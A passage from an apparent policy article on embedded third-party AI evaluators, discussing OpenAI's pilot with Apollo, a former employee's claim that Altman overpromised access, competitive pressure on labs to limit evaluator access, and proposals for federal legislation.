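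Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed OpenAI employees, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his claim that Altman overpromised. It should become clearer whether OpenAI is walking the promise back or building up to it when Apollo's four months end. A second phase that includes Slack access and private interviews would support OpenAI's account.

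Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, extends the criticism to both companies. He thinks even a well-meaning lab finds full access expensive and annoying to provide, because it has intellectual property to protect. If so, competition will keep pushing labs to narrow the access they give, and the lab that gives the most will take the greatest risk of leaks.

A law could apply the same terms to every lab. In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. If the law also had a regulator assign the evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the more thorough audits, a lab couldn't replace an evaluator for publishing an unwelcome report. But legislators would have to specify what access evaluators get. If the law required only "embedded evaluators", OpenAI's pilot could satisfy it without giving them the right to interview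 any employee in private.
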